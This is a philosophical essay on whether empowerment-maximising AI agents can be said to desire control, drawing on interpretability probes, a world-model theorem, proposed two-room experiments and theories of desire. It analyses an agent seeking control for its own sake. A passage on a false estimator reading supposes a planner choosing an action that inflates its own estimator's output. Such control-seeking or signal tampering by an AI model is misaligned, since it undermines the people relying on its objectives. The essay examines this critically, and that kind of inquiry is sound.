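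They looked for plans with *linear probes*, simple classifiers used to read a given piece of information from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all. Another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board, so the information was already present in the network and was not computed by the probes.

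Together, the predictions for all the squares on the board formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and in some cases the network dropped a direct route that turned out to be blocked. When the experimenters made the agent stand still for five moves, which gave it fifteen more rounds of computation, the plan decoded by the probes predicted the agent's later actions more accurately.

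Decoding a plan does not prove that the agent uses it. To test this, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, and changed the network's activity at particular squares:

$$g'_{x,y}=g_{x,y}+w_k.$$

Here g is the network's activity at square (x, y), and w_k is the direction the probe found for prediction k, such as "will never step here". They marked the short route as unused and changed the plan to follow the long one. In levels where the agent had two possible paths, it took the long one in 90 to 99% of cases, depending on the layer they altered, compared with 28 to 34% after random changes of similar size. In levels where a box had two possible routes, the agent pushed it along the long one in 56 to 81% of cases, compared with 4 to 32% after random changes.

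Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They have strong evidence that the plans influence the agent's actions, but their evidence that the agent evaluates its plans consists mainly of examples in which it revised them. They also found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they say it remains open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

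The Sokoban agent's plans show that a network can learn a calculation nobody programmed, even when it trains without a world model. They are not evidence that empowerment training produces a representation of control, because the agent was rewarded for solving puzzles.

One could examine the ant in a similar way, looking for an empowerment value instead of a route. The experimenter would compute the true empowerment of many states and train a probe to predict it from the actor's activity. The test states would need to include some where empowerment doesn't track its usual correlates, such as open ice or a cramped corner full of working switches. A probe that succeeded only in ordinary rooms might be reading distance from the walls. The experimenter would then raise the represented value of one place and see whether the ant went there. The results described above for the ant and the pendulum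 controller cover only their behaviour and estimated empowerment, so they don't show what such a probe would find.

### What a sufficiently general agent must encode

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works, regardless of its architecture or training.

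The theorem is about an agent that receives a goal as input and acts on it. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The environment has finitely many states, all of which the agent observes fully. It has at least two actions, its rules do not change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent must succeed at every such goal with at least 1 − δ times the best achievable probability. Its policy then determines an estimate of the probability P of each transition, with an error of at most

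$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a door that opens half the time, with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 at n = 51 and about 0.0105 at n = 5,001. The estimate is more accurate when the agent can manage longer tasks, even if it often fails at them.

The proof extracts the model by offering the agent alternatives and observing which one it pursues. In a simplified version, the agent can satisfy its instructions by getting the door to open either in at most k of 100 pushes or in more than k. A competent agent starts on the alternative that is more likely to succeed. Its choice switches as k passes the expected number of openings, so the value of k at the switch reveals the probability that a push opens the door.

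The result does not apply to *myopic* agents, whose goals all concern only the state right after the next action. Such an agent can act optimally even if its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities.

Richens and colleagues also tested the extraction on agents that did not meet the theorem's conditions. In random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, these agents failed completely at some goals of every length. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and more accurate for agents that could handle longer tasks.

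In a fully observed environment, one can compute empowerment from the transition probabilities alone, so an agent that met the theorem's conditions exactly would encode enough information to determine the empowerment of every state. Richens and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. Such an agent might never do the calculation, though. The theorem shows that a model can be recovered from the policy, but, as Richens and colleagues stress, it does not show that the agent uses the model for planning or anything else.

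The ant's empowerment policy does not meet the theorem's conditions. It takes no goal as input and was trained for a single objective, so nobody can test it with the series of alternatives that the proof requires. The skill policy trained alongside it comes a little closer, but its skills are not a full set of goals in the theorem's sense. Experiments are still needed to determine whether policies like these contain a model.

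### Two rooms and a cut cable

Such an experiment could follow a procedure from research on animal learning called *contingency degradation*. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then delivers food just as often when the rat doesn't press. Whether the rat presses now carries no information about the food, so its empowerment over the food has fallen to zero. A rat that presses to get food should press less, while a rat that presses out of habit should carry on.

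The following test applies this idea to empowerment agents. It is a proposal, and its predictions follow from the agents' designs, not from experiments.

An agent stands at a junction between two rooms. Room L has a panel with eight settings, each of which lights a different lamp. Room R has a panel with two settings and two lamps. On each visit the agent must choose one setting, and then it returns to the junction. Over a horizon of one action, the agent's empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits in L and log₂ 2 = 1 bit in R. This calculation counts only the lamps, because if it also counted the switch positions, L would still score 3 bits with its panel disconnected from the lamps. Every agent either has learned that L is better or computes it.

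The experimenter now cuts the cable to L's panel, out of the agents' sight. All eight settings then leave the lamps dark, so empowerment in L is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. To give the agents the same evidence, the experimenter takes each one on the same ten visits, one for every setting in both rooms. Then the experimenter lets each agent choose a room.

A planner that updates its model one setting at a time needs all eight failures to rank R above L. After the first, its model still has eight possible outcomes, seven working lamps and darkness, so L keeps its 3 bits. After seven failures, L is worth 1 bit, the same as R. The eighth brings L to zero, and the planner chooses R. A planner that guessed that a cable was cut would switch to R after fewer failures. A planner that doesn't update its model after the visits keeps computing 3 bits for L and chooses L.

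The learner that stores a value for each room changes more slowly. Let its values start at 3 and 1, and let it move a fifth of the way towards the bonus after each visit:

$$Q\leftarrow Q+0.2\,(\hat{\mathfrak E}-Q).$$

If the estimator learns from the same visits as the planner, its bonus for L is 3 bits after the first failure, then falls gradually, and reaches 0 only after the eighth. By then the learner's value for L has dropped to 1.70, which is still above 1. The learner should choose L three more times, receive nothing, and switch to R when the value reaches 0.87. If the estimator's data included the cut cable from the start and the bonus fell to 0 at once, the learner would need only five visits to switch, but it would be getting information that the other agents lack.

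A frozen policy without memory chooses L. The visits change neither its parameters nor what it observes at the junction, so its action probabilities stay the same. An agent with frozen Q-values and no memory also chooses L, because its stored values remain 3 and 1.

For a frozen policy with memory, the prediction depends on its training. If the wiring never changed during training, tracking it brought no benefit, and the policy will probably choose L. If cables often failed, the policy may have learned to remember which panels respond, and it may choose R. The test requires the policy's memory to carry over from the visits to the choice. The Crafter agent of Ji and colleagues belongs in this group once its training ends, since its network has a memory as well as Q-values.

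| Agent | What decides its choice | Choice after the ten visits |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with an updated model | Computed empowerment, 0 against 1 bit | R |
| Planner with a stale model | Computed empowerment, 3 against 1 bit | L |
| Value learner still in training | Stored values, 1.70 against 1 | L three more times, then R |
| Frozen policy without memory | Unchanged parameters and an unchanged view | L |
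| Frozen policy with memory | Parameters, view and a record of the visits | R if training taught it to track wiring, otherwise probably L |

An agent that chooses L may still compute control. The planner with the stale model computes it at every step and chooses L, just as an agent acting from habit would. A memoryless policy may also represent control and still choose L, because it can neither see nor remember the change. A fair test of that policy requires a cut cable that is visible from the junction, and training that included visible cables, some of them cut.

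An agent could also choose R for several reasons. The value learner does so using two stored numbers, without a model of what a switch does. The policy with memory might be tracking how much it can influence, or it might be avoiding rooms where the lamps stay dark. Cutting the cable removes both the outcomes and the agent's influence over them, so it is more like withholding the rat's food than like contingency degradation.

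In a stricter version, L's panel lights one of the eight lamps at random, whatever the agent does. The lamps are as varied as before, with an entropy of 3 bits, but knowing the setting removes none of that uncertainty, so empowerment is zero. A policy that favors rooms where the lamps vary stays with L, while one that tracks its influence moves to R. The agents need more evidence in this version. Eight visits to L, one per setting, would light about five different lamps on average. A planner that assumed no noise would mistake this for a new wiring scheme with more than 2 bits of empowerment and keep choosing L. An agent has to try the same setting several times to discover that it has no effect on the lamps.

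Swapping the two rooms before any cable is cut would expose a routine, because a policy that has only learned to turn left would walk into R. The experimenter could also offer a choice between a room with eight switches that all work the same two lamps, worth 1 bit, and a room with four switches that each light a different lamp, worth 2 bits. A policy attracted by the number of switches would pick the first room. A policy that passed all of these tests could still rely on some correlate of empowerment that nobody varied, but far fewer plausible ones would remain.

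### A false reading for a dead room

The two-room test changes the world but leaves the estimator working. A second test makes the estimator wrong. The experimenter repairs L's cable, so that empowerment in L is 3 bits again, and adds a room D in which nothing the agent does has any effect, then alters the estimator so that it reports 5 bits for D.

A planner that takes its values from the estimator goes to D, because 5 is more than 3. It does so even if its world model correctly predicts that nothing in D will respond, because it compares only the estimates. An experimenter could mislead Mohamed and Rezende's agent in this way, since it uses a learned estimator.

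A frozen policy that never uses the estimator behaves as it did before, whatever the estimator's output. The value learner still in training comes to prefer D to L only after repeated visits to D, while the planner needs no visits. If the learner's value for D starts at 0 and it occasionally goes there to explore, that value reaches 2.95 after four visits and 3.36 after five, and from then on it prefers D.

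If the estimator had overrated dead rooms throughout training, the policy would probably have learned to go to them. It would keep going there even after someone corrected the estimator, whereas the planner would stop at the next step.

The planner's move to D shows that the reported number controls its choice, but not that its objective is to get a high number. A driver with a broken fuel gauge also acts on a false reading, though she needs fuel. A further test could give the planner an action that makes the estimator report 5 bits everywhere from the next step on, but leaves the planner in a room with no working switches. A planner that scores the predicted room with its present estimator gains nothing from this action and won't choose it. A planner designed to predict and maximise what the estimator will report later will choose it. Both may be called empowerment planners, and both would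 have followed the false reading into D.

The false reading does not change what the frozen policy does, but this shows only that the policy does not use the external estimator when it acts, which its design already implied. The policy might still have its own estimate. To change that estimate, the experimenter would have to intervene inside the network, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban agent's plans, by finding the activity that represents the empowerment of D and increasing it. If the policy then went to D, and random changes of the same size did not send it there, it would be relying on an internal estimate of control much as the planner relies on an external one. If it did not go to D, the probe might have found a quantity that the network represents but does not use to choose actions, or the policy might have no such estimate.

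## Desire as a state that guides action

Finding an internal estimate of control that steers a policy would reveal how the policy works, but whether the policy wants control would still depend on what a desire is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory ties desire to action. In its simplest version, an organism desires something if it is disposed to act to bring it about. For example, Janet may desire a yellow mango without going to the shop for one, as long as she would go if it were less trouble. On this theory, her feelings at the thought of mangoes are not essential to the desire.

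The simple version counts too many dispositions as desires. A woman who tends to stutter is disposed to act so as to stutter, but she has no desire to. Michael Smith and, in similar terms, Robert Stalnaker therefore add beliefs about means. In Smith's version, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. If Janet hears that the shop is closed, she will try the market, whereas the woman with the stutter doesn't look for ways to stutter.

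Dennis Stampe described a belief that still counts as a desire on this account. A tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and the belief makes him so nervous that he serves that way. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau avoid this problem by defining a desire as a state whose *function* is to produce actions that satisfy it. The player's belief causes double faults, but that isn't its function. This definition is easy to apply to machines, because one can often look up what a component is for.

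### Knowledge of consequences and the value of outcomes

Psychologists who study animals need criteria they can test without asking the animal. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* credits Dickinson and Balleine with defining goal-directed action as action that combines information about what it causes and how valuable that outcome is. By this definition, an animal that has both kinds of information but can't combine them does not act in a goal-directed way.

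Contingency degradation, the procedure behind the two-room test, tests whether an animal knows what its action causes. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a companion procedure, *devaluation*, which tests whether the animal acts on the outcome's present value. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets and to pull a chain for sugar solution. The experimenter lets it eat pellets until it is full, then offers it the lever and chain again. If the rat is acting on the present value of the outcomes, it turns to the chain at once. Shea (2008), in *Concepts in Decision Making*, calls this immediate sensitivity the signature of the goal-directed system. A rat that presses out of habit changes only after a good deal of disappointing experience. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* recounts that rats respond to devaluation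 after moderate training but not after overtraining.

These psychologists were not writing about empowerment, and applying their criteria to it requires care in defining the outcome. When the experimenter cuts the cable in the two-room test, walking left still leads to room L, but being in L is worth less, so the cut is a devaluation for the choice of room. It also removes the effect of choosing a setting on the panel.

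An experimenter could also devalue control itself by editing a planner's program to multiply every empowerment value by −1. The planner would then head for the nearest corner. Control wouldn't lose its value without an experimenter, because a planner doesn't become sated with control the way a rat becomes sated with pellets. But the definition only requires choices to depend on the value, whether or not the value changes by itself.

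### Butlin on what makes a learning system an agent

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) uses criteria of a different kind to decide which machine-learning systems are agents. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's account of action. On this account, a bird's pecking at red pellets is an action if some state of its visual system correlates with red pellets, the bird learns to peck when it is in that state, and it learns this partly because of the correlation. Butlin objects that AlexNet, a network that labels images, also meets these conditions even though it doesn't pursue anything. In training, it acquires a pattern of activity that correlates with pandas and learns to output "panda" because of that correlation.

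AlexNet's outputs don't affect which image comes next, so it can't learn to produce one output for the sake of a later one. Learning of this kind is central to Butlin's "instrumental view", on which an entity is an agent if and only if it produces some outputs selectively in response to inputs, as a result of a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. A process is sensitive in this way if information about how outputs affect later inputs influences it, and if it functions to promote a specific form of feedback over whole episodes. Q-learning qualifies because it assigns credit for a late reward to the earlier actions that led to it. R-Max also qualifies because it learns a model from experience and uses it to calculate the cumulative reward of every course of action up to a fixed number of steps ahead.

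On Butlin's account, a frozen policy still counts as an agent because past learning explains its outputs, so the ant of Ji and colleagues remains an agent after training. A planner whose programmer supplied the model, such as the block-world planner with its perfect built-in model, is not an agent because it learns nothing. Butlin did not discuss either system, but what he says about planning and frozen systems applies to them.

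On Butlin's view, training history alone can sometimes determine whether a network is an agent. If someone trained a second network by supervised learning to copy the ant's every action, Butlin would deny that the copy was an agent, even though both would walk to the middle of the arena. On the simple dispositional theory, the two have the same desires because they have the same dispositions to act.

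Butlin's account applies less clearly to a greedy empowerment planner that learns its model. The planner is sensitive to the effects of its actions, but it compares only the next states, whereas R-Max adds up reward over several steps. It also calculates its empowerment values itself rather than receiving them from the environment. A planner that learned its model and summed empowerment along a path would fit his description better.

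Butlin's account of goals is also not an account of desire. He takes a system's goal to be a standard of success set by its history of learning. For a system trained by reinforcement learning, that standard is greater cumulative reward, so the ant's goal would be the bonus. This doesn't conflict with Turner's argument, which is about what the ant's own processing aims at. Butlin says he is not describing what it is to have a goal in mind, or the difference between goal-directed and habitual behaviour. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach to agency. It makes the essential property an ability to model the counterfactual outcomes of one's actions, which a planner exercises at every step, even if it has never learned anything.

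### Dennett and successful prediction

Dennett's 1981 paper *True Believers* contrasts two views of belief. For a realist, whether someone has a particular belief is like whether she has a particular virus. It is an objective fact about her internal state, and other people can often guess it reliably. For an interpretationist, it is more like whether she has style.

Dennett's own position draws on both. He recommends predicting what a system will do by working out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and expecting it to act rationally on those beliefs and desires. Whether this strategy works is an objective matter, but Dennett holds that if it works well enough, there is no further question about whether the system really has the beliefs and desires. Protevi (2016) summarises the thesis in notes for a philosophy course, saying that an intentional system is one whose behaviour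 this strategy predicts well.

### The case that the planner wants control

Dennett's standard is easy for an empowerment planner to meet, since "it will go where it expects to have the most options" predicts most of what it does. The more interesting argument uses the stricter standards:

1. The planner has a model of what its actions would lead to, and this model plays the role of belief.
2. The planner evaluates the predicted states by their empowerment.
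3. Its choices depend on both the model and the evaluation, so that a change in either can change what it does.
4. A state that combines with beliefs about means in this way, and so produces action, is a desire for whatever it ranks highly.

If the premises hold, the planner desires to be in states of high empowerment, which is to say that it desires control.

The third premise is the easiest to check. Cutting L's cable changes the updated model, so the planner goes to R. Reversing the sign of the evaluation makes the planner go into a corner.

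The first premise needs more defence, because predicting things is not enough for belief. Philosophers distinguish belief from desire by "direction of fit". A belief is like a statement, which is false if it doesn't match the world, and a desire is like a command, which a change in the world can fulfil. A planner that predicts an open door and finds it locked should correct its model, whereas one that computes an empowerment of 2.58 bits in a corner has no error to correct and instead leaves the corner. So in planners that learn, the predictive model and the empowerment calculation differ in the way belief and desire do. The planner with the stale model never corrects its prediction about L's panel, and one could fairly deny that this prediction is a belief. The block-world agents are somewhere in between, because their model of how blocks and lava behave never changed, but they updated the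 positions of the blocks and lava at every step.

### Is a decision rule a desire?

Someone may accept all this and reply that maximising empowerment is simply what the program does. A person can reason by a rule of logic without having a belief about that rule, and a planner can likewise follow the rule "take the action that leads to the highest empowerment" without having a corresponding desire. Desires also come and go, while the rule applies for as long as the program runs.

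The rule "take the action with the highest value" is not a desire, but the evaluation that supplies the values is a separate part of the agent. A designer can replace it without changing the rule or the model. Shah and colleagues did this when they had an agent maximise another agent's empowerment. The game companion of Guckelsberger and colleagues weighs three such values against each other. The evaluation determines which predicted states the agent will try to bring about, and this is the role that the dispositional theory assigns to desire.

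A desire can also be permanent. Psychological hedonists hold that people have just one intrinsic desire, for pleasure, and that it is innate. They may well be wrong about people, but such a state would still be a desire even though it was inborn and lifelong. Philosophers also distinguish *standing* desires, which a person has even when they play no part in her thinking, from *occurrent* ones, which are active now. The planner's evaluation function resembles a standing desire, and the values it computes when the planner is in a corner, 3 bits for leaving and 2.58 for staying, resemble an occurrent one.

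### The comparison with a thermostat

Dennett was willing to take the intentional stance even towards a thermostat. On this stance, the thermostat closes the switch because it perceives that the room is below 65 degrees, wants the room to be at 65, and thinks that closing the switch will help. Many people regard this as a reason to reject his view, and they may suspect that a planner with a single hard-coded criterion differs from a thermostat only in doing more calculation.

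*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a useful "unity condition". An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. In all these episodes, the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it, but no single chemical explanation covers just those episodes. In a thermostat, one mechanism already explains every case in which it closes the switch, so saying that the thermostat wants something does not unify those cases any further.

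The block-world planners do better. They dug staircases, cleared away blocks, laid bridges and dammed lava. These actions have little in common as movements, but each increased the number of places the agent could reach or kept that number from falling.

However, a single mechanism, the planner's program, explains all these cases. If any unified mechanistic explanation rules out desire, then the planner has no desires, and the reason is that its programmers know how it works. I think the best reply is that this explanation is compatible with the one in terms of desire. It describes a model, an evaluation and a choice that depends on both, which is what the dispositional theory says a belief and a desire amount to when they produce an action. The mechanistic explanation of a thermostat describes only a strip of metal that bends, with no model or evaluation.

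The objection that the planner is too simple to have desires is stronger under *holistic* theories, which count a state as a desire if it has enough of the features that desires typically have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a disposition to act, pleasure in getting the thing, displeasure in lacking it, a tendency to believe that it is good, and attention that keeps returning to reasons for it. The planner clearly has the disposition to act, but nothing in its design suggests pleasure or a belief about goodness, so a holist could reasonably say that it has too few of these features.

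### The number and what it measures

A planner with a faulty model may settle beside a locked door, where its computed empowerment is high but its actual empowerment is not. One might conclude that it only ever wanted a high computed value.

The same reasoning would show that Janet doesn't want mangoes. She goes to the fridge because she believes there is a mango in it, even if her brother has already eaten it. We don't infer from this that she wants to believe she has a mango. She wants the mango, and her belief explains why she looks for it in the fridge. Likewise, the planner's number can represent how much control a state offers, in which case a wrong number is a mistake about control.

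The reply fails for a planner designed to maximise its estimator's future output. Such a planner is like a version of Janet who would prefer a pill that made her believe she had a mango to a real mango.

Even where the reply works, the number represents control only if it measures control well enough. A planner that used the tree-search score of Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues would want something slightly different from empowerment.

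### Wanting influence and never using it

The planner may reach a state of high empowerment and then do nothing with it, because it seeks the ability to influence its environment, whether or not it uses that ability. A person who wanted control would presumably also want to use it.

People want abilities they may never use, such as those that savings or a spare key provide. They usually want these for the sake of something else, and it would be odd to want a spare key with no interest in ever opening the door. The dispositional theory would still count this as a desire, because it doesn't require desires to make sense to others. Standing still doesn't show that the planner has lost its desire either, since it would come out again if someone pushed it into a corner.

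There is some evidence that people respond to a quantity similar to empowerment. Liljeholm (2021) reviews behavioural and neuroscientific data on "instrumental divergence", which is how much the available actions differ in the outcomes they tend to produce, and argues that it may motivate goal-directed choice. This measure is closely related to one-step empowerment. Liljeholm also argues that theories of goal-directed behaviour are unsuitable as accounts of agency because they conflate an action's influence on outcomes with reward. An empowerment planner values that influence itself, so the usual tests need special care to distinguish influence from reward.

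The objection does show that "the planner wants control" is imprecise. The planner wants to be *able* to bring about many different sensor readings within its horizon. In the block world, where only positions counted, it wanted to be able to reach many places.

For a greedy planner, the content of the desire is even narrower. Wanting to drink tea soon is a different desire from wanting to drink it eventually. The greedy planner never goes through the doorway to the better hall. If it wanted as much control as possible in the long run, and its model included the hall, it would be disposed to take the steps that lead there. It has no such disposition, so it wants the most control it can have one step from now. Only a planner that sums empowerment along a path has the more familiar, patient desire.

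### The frozen policy by the same standards

On the simple dispositional theory, the trained ant has a desire because it reliably walks to the middle of its arena. As long as the ant stays in that arena, the theory gives no reason to call this a desire for control rather than for the middle or for open space. But dispositions include what the ant would do elsewhere. If it would walk onto ice to get away from the walls, any desire it has is for a correlate of control rather than control itself.

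Smith's version also requires beliefs about means, and nobody has shown that the ant has any. The plans inside the Sokoban agent suggest that a frozen network could have them. If experimenters found that the ant's network predicted where its steps would lead, estimated how much influence it would have there, and chose its steps based on that estimate, the ant would meet the same standard as the planner. Its fixed parameters would not disqualify it, because the planner's program doesn't change either.

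Without such a finding, the ant does not meet the animal psychologists' criteria for a desire for control. A frozen policy without memory keeps choosing L after the cable has gone dead, much as an overtrained rat keeps pressing for pellets it no longer wants. But the rat's pressing shows only that no desire for pellets guides *this* action, and its other behaviour, such as what it eats when offered a choice, may reveal what it does want. We have no other behaviour to examine in the ant's case.

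Agents that act on Q-values, like the Crafter agent of Ji and colleagues, are harder to classify. A Q-value can be false, as a belief can, but it also moves the agent to act, as a desire does. Philosophers call hypothetical states with both directions of fit "besires". The agent doesn't separately store what an action leads to, so it can't combine that outcome with a new value. It therefore fails the devaluation test until it has relearned its Q-values.

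It is debatable whether desire requires separate descriptive and evaluative parts. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) notes that standard accounts of reinforcement learning separate the representation of states from the reward function, and proposes an alternative in which the descriptive and evaluative aspects emerge together from an agent's goal. If this alternative better explains purposeful behaviour, the lack of a clean division in a trained network is weaker evidence that the network has no desires.

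The frozen policy most easily counts as having a desire on Dennett's view, which doesn't require anyone to look inside it. Suppose an interpreter watches a policy in 100 new arenas, ten of which have ice in the middle. If the policy avoids the ice every time, "it wants control" predicts its behaviour in all 100 arenas and "it wants to be far from walls" in only 90, so the interpreter should credit it with a desire for control. If it walks onto the ice every time, the second description predicts all 100 and the first only 90, so the interpreter should credit it with a desire to be far from walls. In the original arena both descriptions predict equally well, and for an interpretationist there may be no fact about which is right.

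An interpreter can also keep a description of what a policy wants by changing the beliefs attributed to it. If a policy keeps returning to the dead panel in L, the interpreter could say that it wants control and falsely believes that the panel works. But the policy has tried all eight settings, and a rational agent that remembered this would have concluded that the panel is dead. The interpreter therefore has to add that the policy forgets every visit. With that addition, the description predicts no more than "it always goes to L", which takes less effort to apply.

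### Control for its own sake or as a means

A desire is *intrinsic* if the agent wants something at least partly for its own sake, and merely *instrumental* if the agent wants it only as a means to something else. If a planner evaluates states by empowerment alone, its desire for control is intrinsic, because control serves no further goal. Laying a block over a stream of lava is a means to more control. Standing next to a box it can push is one way of having control, so it isn't exactly a means to it. Philosophers call a desire for an instance of something intrinsically desired a *realizer* desire.

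A planner that evaluates only task reward may also keep its options open. For example, it carries a key because its model predicts that the exit may be locked, and it stops valuing the key once it learns that the exit is open. Its desire for control is instrumental and lasts only as long as it believes that control will help it get reward.

A planner that maximises a weighted sum of task reward and empowerment wants both for their own sake, and the weights set how it trades them off. Suppose each point of task reward counts 1 and each bit of empowerment counts 0.2. The planner can either finish the task for 1 point, after which it can do nothing more, or stay in a room with 3 bits of empowerment and earn no task reward. Over one step, finishing is worth 1 and staying is worth 0.6, so it finishes the task. This choice doesn't prove that it values control only as a means, because it can want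 control for its own sake and want the task reward more.

A better test keeps the task reward equal. Two five-step routes lead to the same goal with the same certainty. One is a bare corridor with 1 bit of empowerment at each step. The other is a hall with 3 bits at each step and switches that can't affect the task. A planner that wants control only as a means has no reason to prefer the hall. The planner with the weighted sum prefers it by 5 × 2 × 0.2 = 2 points, and would give up as much as 2 points of task reward to take it.

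The test can mislead when applied to a frozen policy. The policy may take the hall because halls were correlated with success in training, in which case it has neither desire. The agents in the keys-and-chests maze of Langosco and colleagues collected surplus keys as if they wanted them for their own sake, although training had rewarded them only for opening chests. Conversely, Garg and colleagues phased out their empowerment term halfway through training, and the final policy may have kept only as much of its tendency to seek control as the task rewarded. So whether training included an empowerment bonus is poor evidence of whether a policy has an intrinsic desire for control.

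### Triggering and structuring causes

The planner computes empowerment just before it leaves a corner, whereas the last such computation may have taken place months before the ant walks away from a wall. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, has terms for this difference. A *triggering* cause is an event that comes before an effect and regularly leads to it. A *structuring* cause is what made the trigger produce that effect. For example, moving a computer mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

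The empowerment values that the planner computes help trigger each move, and the programmers' work is the structuring cause. The ant's step is triggered by its observation of the wall. The bonus is only a structuring cause, because it helped produce a network in which such observations lead to such steps. A value learner still in training combines both, because each bonus changes its stored values and those values trigger its next choice.

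On the dispositional theory, a desire has to be at work in the agent when it acts, so roughly speaking, the planner acts out of a concern for control and the ant doesn't. But Dretske distinguished structuring causes from triggering causes to show how facts about representation can be structuring causes of behaviour, even though biological events trigger it. The bird pecks when its visual system enters a certain state, and learning connected that state to pecking because it indicated red pellets. On this view, the bonus can help explain what the ant does for a reason, even though the bonus is in the past. The hard-coded planner has a weaker claim to act out of a concern for control, because its states got their effects from a programmer and not from its own learning.

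Dennett asked why learning, rather than evolution or design, must establish the connection. The simplest answer is that plants and thermostats would otherwise count as agents, though Butlin, who mentions this answer, finds it unsatisfying. Dretske's example of such a plant was the scarlet gilia, whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. The empowerment planner seems to weaken the answer further. Requiring an agent to have a model of what its actions lead to, and an evaluation on which its choice depends, would exclude both the plant and the thermostat, and the planner meets this requirement without having learned anything.

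Butlin suggests that autonomy might be a further reason, since an agent should have some independence from what its designers knew. The planner only partly meets this condition. Nobody programmed the staircases and dams it built in the block world, but the designers fully specified in advance what made one state better than another.

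## Desire as what the agent learns from

The theories discussed so far define desire by how an agent chooses. In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), and later with Nomy Arpaly in *In Praise of Desire* (2014), Timothy Schroeder argued that a desire is instead defined by its role in learning from reward, and that action and pleasure are only its usual effects. If he is right, an empowerment planner that learns nothing from reward has no desire for control, while a system in the middle of empowerment training may have one.

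In Arpaly and Schroeder's formula, which Pober (2024) quotes in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, to desire P intrinsically is "to constitute P as a reward". An organism does this if its representations of P tend to contribute to a reward signal, and a signal counts as a reward signal because it drives a particular kind of learning. The brain continually compares the reward it is receiving with the reward it expected:

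$$\delta_t = r_t - \hat r_t.$$

A positive δ makes whatever the organism just did more likely in similar circumstances, and a negative δ makes it less likely. In Arpaly and Schroeder's example, Juan, an inexperienced dancer, steps back as his partner approaches, and the partner smiles. If Juan's brain responds with a positive learning signal, he desires the smile or something it stands for, such as his partner's approval.

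People keep their desires while they sleep, so a desire can't be the reward signal itself. Schroeder identifies it with a lasting organisation of the brain that would make representations of the desired thing contribute to reward signals if they occurred. Pober compares this to a light bulb wired to a switch, where the connection exists whether or not anyone turns the light on. A desire is intrinsic only if the representation could also keep producing reward signals without being associated with anything else. Someone who would stop finding coins rewarding if coins could no longer buy anything wants them only as a means.

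### Evidence from dopamine

Schroeder mainly argues that the familiar effects of desire have a common cause. Desires move people to act, make them feel pleasure and direct their attention, and he traces all three effects to midbrain cells that release dopamine. He interprets the output of these cells as a learning signal.

In *Can machines have desires?*, Tan reviews some of the evidence. In severe Parkinson's disease, dopamine cells die and the patient can become completely paralysed, unable to act even on a belief about what would be right. In one experiment, researchers played rats a tone and then stimulated their dopamine cells. The rats' brains became better at processing that tone, unless the researchers had blocked the dopamine receptors in the areas that process sound.

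The philosopher Carolyn Morillo used the same method but concluded that the release of dopamine simply is pleasure, which would make desires episodes of pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, in Schroeder's favour, that rats that have lost their dopamine systems still seem to enjoy sweet tastes. Reward can also occur without pleasure. Hospitalised heroin addicts pressed a lever 3,000 times in 45 minutes for a dose of morphine that gave them no pleasure and they rated as worthless, but they wouldn't do it for salt water.

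### Objections to the theory

On this theory, a creature that could neither move nor feel could still have desires, as long as it could represent things and learn from them in the right way. It could desire sunny days without enjoying them or being disposed to do anything about them. Many philosophers find this hard to accept, since our ordinary idea of desire is about acting and feeling. Defenders reply that desire may be a natural kind, like gold. People recognised gold by its colour long before they knew its atomic structure, which they could not have discovered by thinking about the word. This reply works only if desire is a natural kind, which is part of what is in dispute.

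A review of *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews argues that Schroeder conflates two senses of "reward". In psychology a reward is whatever reinforces behaviour, even without the animal's awareness, whereas in ordinary speech it is something one earns or works towards. Schroeder argues that being rewarded in the ordinary sense means getting something one desires, so a theory of reinforcement should also show what desire is. That step fails if the two senses differ. The argument from a common cause does not need this step, because it starts from what dopamine does rather than from the meaning of "reward".

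The reviewer also objects to what the theory implies about hunger. Schroeder's intrinsic desires are stable but appetite comes and goes, so he has to say that a hungry child wants a bread roll only as a means to keeping blood sugar and the like at proper levels. The reviewer finds it implausible that this is all the child wants for its own sake.

The reviewer also objects to Schroeder's account of pleasure because dopamine signals are mixed. They respond to novelty and uncertainty as well as reward, and about 14% of dopamine cells fire at unpleasant stimuli, at least while the animal seems to have a chance of controlling the stimuli. The reviewer suggests that the signals represent opportunities and challenges for behaviour more than satisfied desires. This would make the signals somewhat closer to empowerment, though the review doesn't mention it.

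Pober accepts that desires are states of the reward system but thinks Arpaly and Schroeder chose the wrong states. A desire has to move us before we get what we want, whereas received reward comes afterwards. He imagines Homer, who buys a chocolate bar he loved as a child. Homer's mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it far too sweet. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, Homer did not desire the bar, though he may have desired a taste that he falsely believed it would have. Pober thinks Homer plainly did desire the bar, and identifies desires with states of *expecting* reward. In one experiment, monkeys learned to press a lever for juice when a light blinked. Their dopamine cells responded to the juice at first, but to the light after training.

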